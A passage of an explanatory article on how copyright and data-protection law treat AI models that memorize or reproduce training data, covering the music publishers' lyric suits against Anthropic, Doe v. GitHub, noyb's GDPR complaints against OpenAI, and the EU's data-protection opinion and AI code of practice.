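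If all these defenses failed, a court could order the company to destroy the model. The *New York Times* has asked for this in its case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Removing only the infringing works would be hard, because unlearning often leaves them recoverable, and someone would first have to identify which works the model has memorized. Cooper and colleagues used more than a year of processor time to test about 0.1% of the books in one training collection. Lemley and Cooper would prefer a rule based only on what a model outputs, under which an effective filter would be a complete fix.

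### The song lyrics case against Anthropic

The publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023 over song lyrics. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Bartz*, they had examples of copying in the output. Their complaint included lyrics that Claude had reproduced on request, according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*.

In January 2025, Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement that settled part of the dispute between Anthropic and the music publishers. Anthropic has to keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics, apply them to new models, and investigate any failure the publishers report. The agreement does not stop Anthropic from training on lyrics. The publishers asked Lee to prohibit that training while the case continued, but she refused in March 2025. She found the request too broad and not necessary to prevent irreparable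 harm, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025).

Lee also dismissed the claim that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by its users, because the publishers had pointed only to unidentified people who might ask for lyrics. The publishers rewrote the claim to say that Anthropic knowingly let Claude output lyrics and profited from it. Loeb & Loeb reports that she allowed that version to proceed in October 2025. A filter could count against a company here, because a company that blocks lyrics presumably knows that people ask for them.

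In March 2026 the publishers asked Lee to rule, without a trial, that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), they argue that Anthropic copied the lyrics for training, that Claude then produced exact lyrics, distorted versions and newly written substitutes, and that Anthropic added its copyright safeguards only after they sued. Anthropic argues that using the lyrics was transformative because they helped Claude understand language, according to PYMNTS.

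If the publishers are right about the timing, the safeguards came too late to block the earlier outputs. US law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 499 songs, the maximum would be about $75 million.

At arguments on October 21, 2026, Judge Lee seemed open to Anthropic's fair-use defense and said that "mash-up" lyrics written by AI might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. But about a week later, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute.

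An exact-match filter can catch the original lyrics, but it may miss distorted versions and has nothing to match against a new song. Better filtering could prevent most future violations if Lee decides that only close copies infringe, but not if she accepts the publishers' argument that AI-written songs unfairly dilute the market.

Other music companies have brought separate cases. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a court dismissed one in November 2026, though the publishers can file a revised complaint. Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* covers an earlier stage of what appears to be the same suit. The table's other two cases come from Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft* and Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion*.

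| Who sued Anthropic | What the suit is about | Reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Universal, Concord and ABKCO | Lyrics of 499 songs, in training and in output | Judge heard arguments in October 2026 |
| Music publishers, in a $3 billion suit that also names Anthropic's chief executive | Lyrics of more than 20,000 songs, sheet music and songbooks | Judge dismissed the claims in November 2026, with permission to revise them |
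| Sony Music and Warner Chappell | Lyrics and sheet music taken from websites, datasets and scanned books | Complaint filed |
| BMG | Training on its compositions, including lyrics | Complaint filed |

The complaints by Sony, Warner Chappell and BMG reportedly focus on how Anthropic obtained and used the music, so a filter on Claude's answers would do little to resolve them.

### Does a near-copy of code count?

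In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers suing over Copilot rely partly on a US law against removing authors' names, license terms and similar information from copies of a work. In 2024 Judge Jon Tigar dismissed this claim because the programmers had not shown that Copilot reproduced their code identically. He then let them ask the Ninth Circuit appeals court whether the law requires an identical copy.

Copilot's match filter is more useful as a legal defense if only identical copies count. It would then target roughly the right outputs, and reworded code that gets past it would not support this claim. If near-copies also count, a function with renamed variables could get past the filter and still break the law. Lemley and Cooper note that the test for ordinary copyright infringement is whether the two works are substantially similar.

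The music publishers use the same law to challenge how Anthropic trained Claude. Loeb & Loeb reports that Lee let them pursue a claim that Anthropic chose training algorithms that removed this information from the lyrics. Because the alleged removal happened during training, changing Claude's output could not undo it.

### Hiding personal data or erasing it

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have their data corrected or erased. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a complaint in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date. It could block answers that mentioned the person's name, but that would also block everything else about him and leave the date uncorrected.

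noyb filed a second complaint in Norway in March 2025. ChatGPT had told a man named Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered two of his children, mixing the invented crime with true details such as his home town. By then, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model and that a company can't satisfy the law by hiding data it continues to process. It asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model.

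This argument is good if the weights contain the false claim, but they may not. The model may have made up the crime when it answered, as with the false stories about Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. Hamburg's data-protection authority went further in July 2024, arguing that language models don't store personal data at all. In its view, people's rights apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, so fixing the output could be enough.

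The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, did not accept that as a general rule. Its *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024, tells regulators to examine each model. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the data from the model or obtain it through ordinary or deliberate queries. Regulators must consider every method someone is reasonably likely to use.

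The Board's test resembles Lemley and Cooper's test for copyright but is stricter. It requires the chance of extraction to be insignificant, even when people attack the model, whereas Lemley and Cooper ask whether extraction is easy. Limits on a model's outputs count as evidence, along with the choice of training data and tests of resistance to attacks. A filter will therefore help most when the developer keeps the weights private.

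The Board also mentions output filters as a way to reduce the harm to people whose data a company uses. This can help the company show that its interest in using the data outweighs their interests. But if the company trained the model unlawfully, a regulator can still fine it, restrict the model's use, or order it to erase the data involved. If erasing only that data isn't possible, the regulator can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, as long as the order is proportionate.

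### What the EU's code of practice asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help them meet this requirement. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but Meta declined to sign.

Signatories promise to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to keep their models from reproducing protected training content in ways that infringe copyright. They also promise to prohibit infringing uses in their terms. The code lets them choose the safeguard and does not require them to remove memorized text from the weights, so an output filter can qualify.

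However, the promise applies even when another company builds the final product. A filter that runs only in the developer's own chatbot, as ChatGPT's name filter did, would not cover those products. For open-source models, the developer can meet the part about prohibited uses with a warning in the documentation, but it must still provide technical safeguards. Those safeguards would have to be in the training data or the weights to be of much use.
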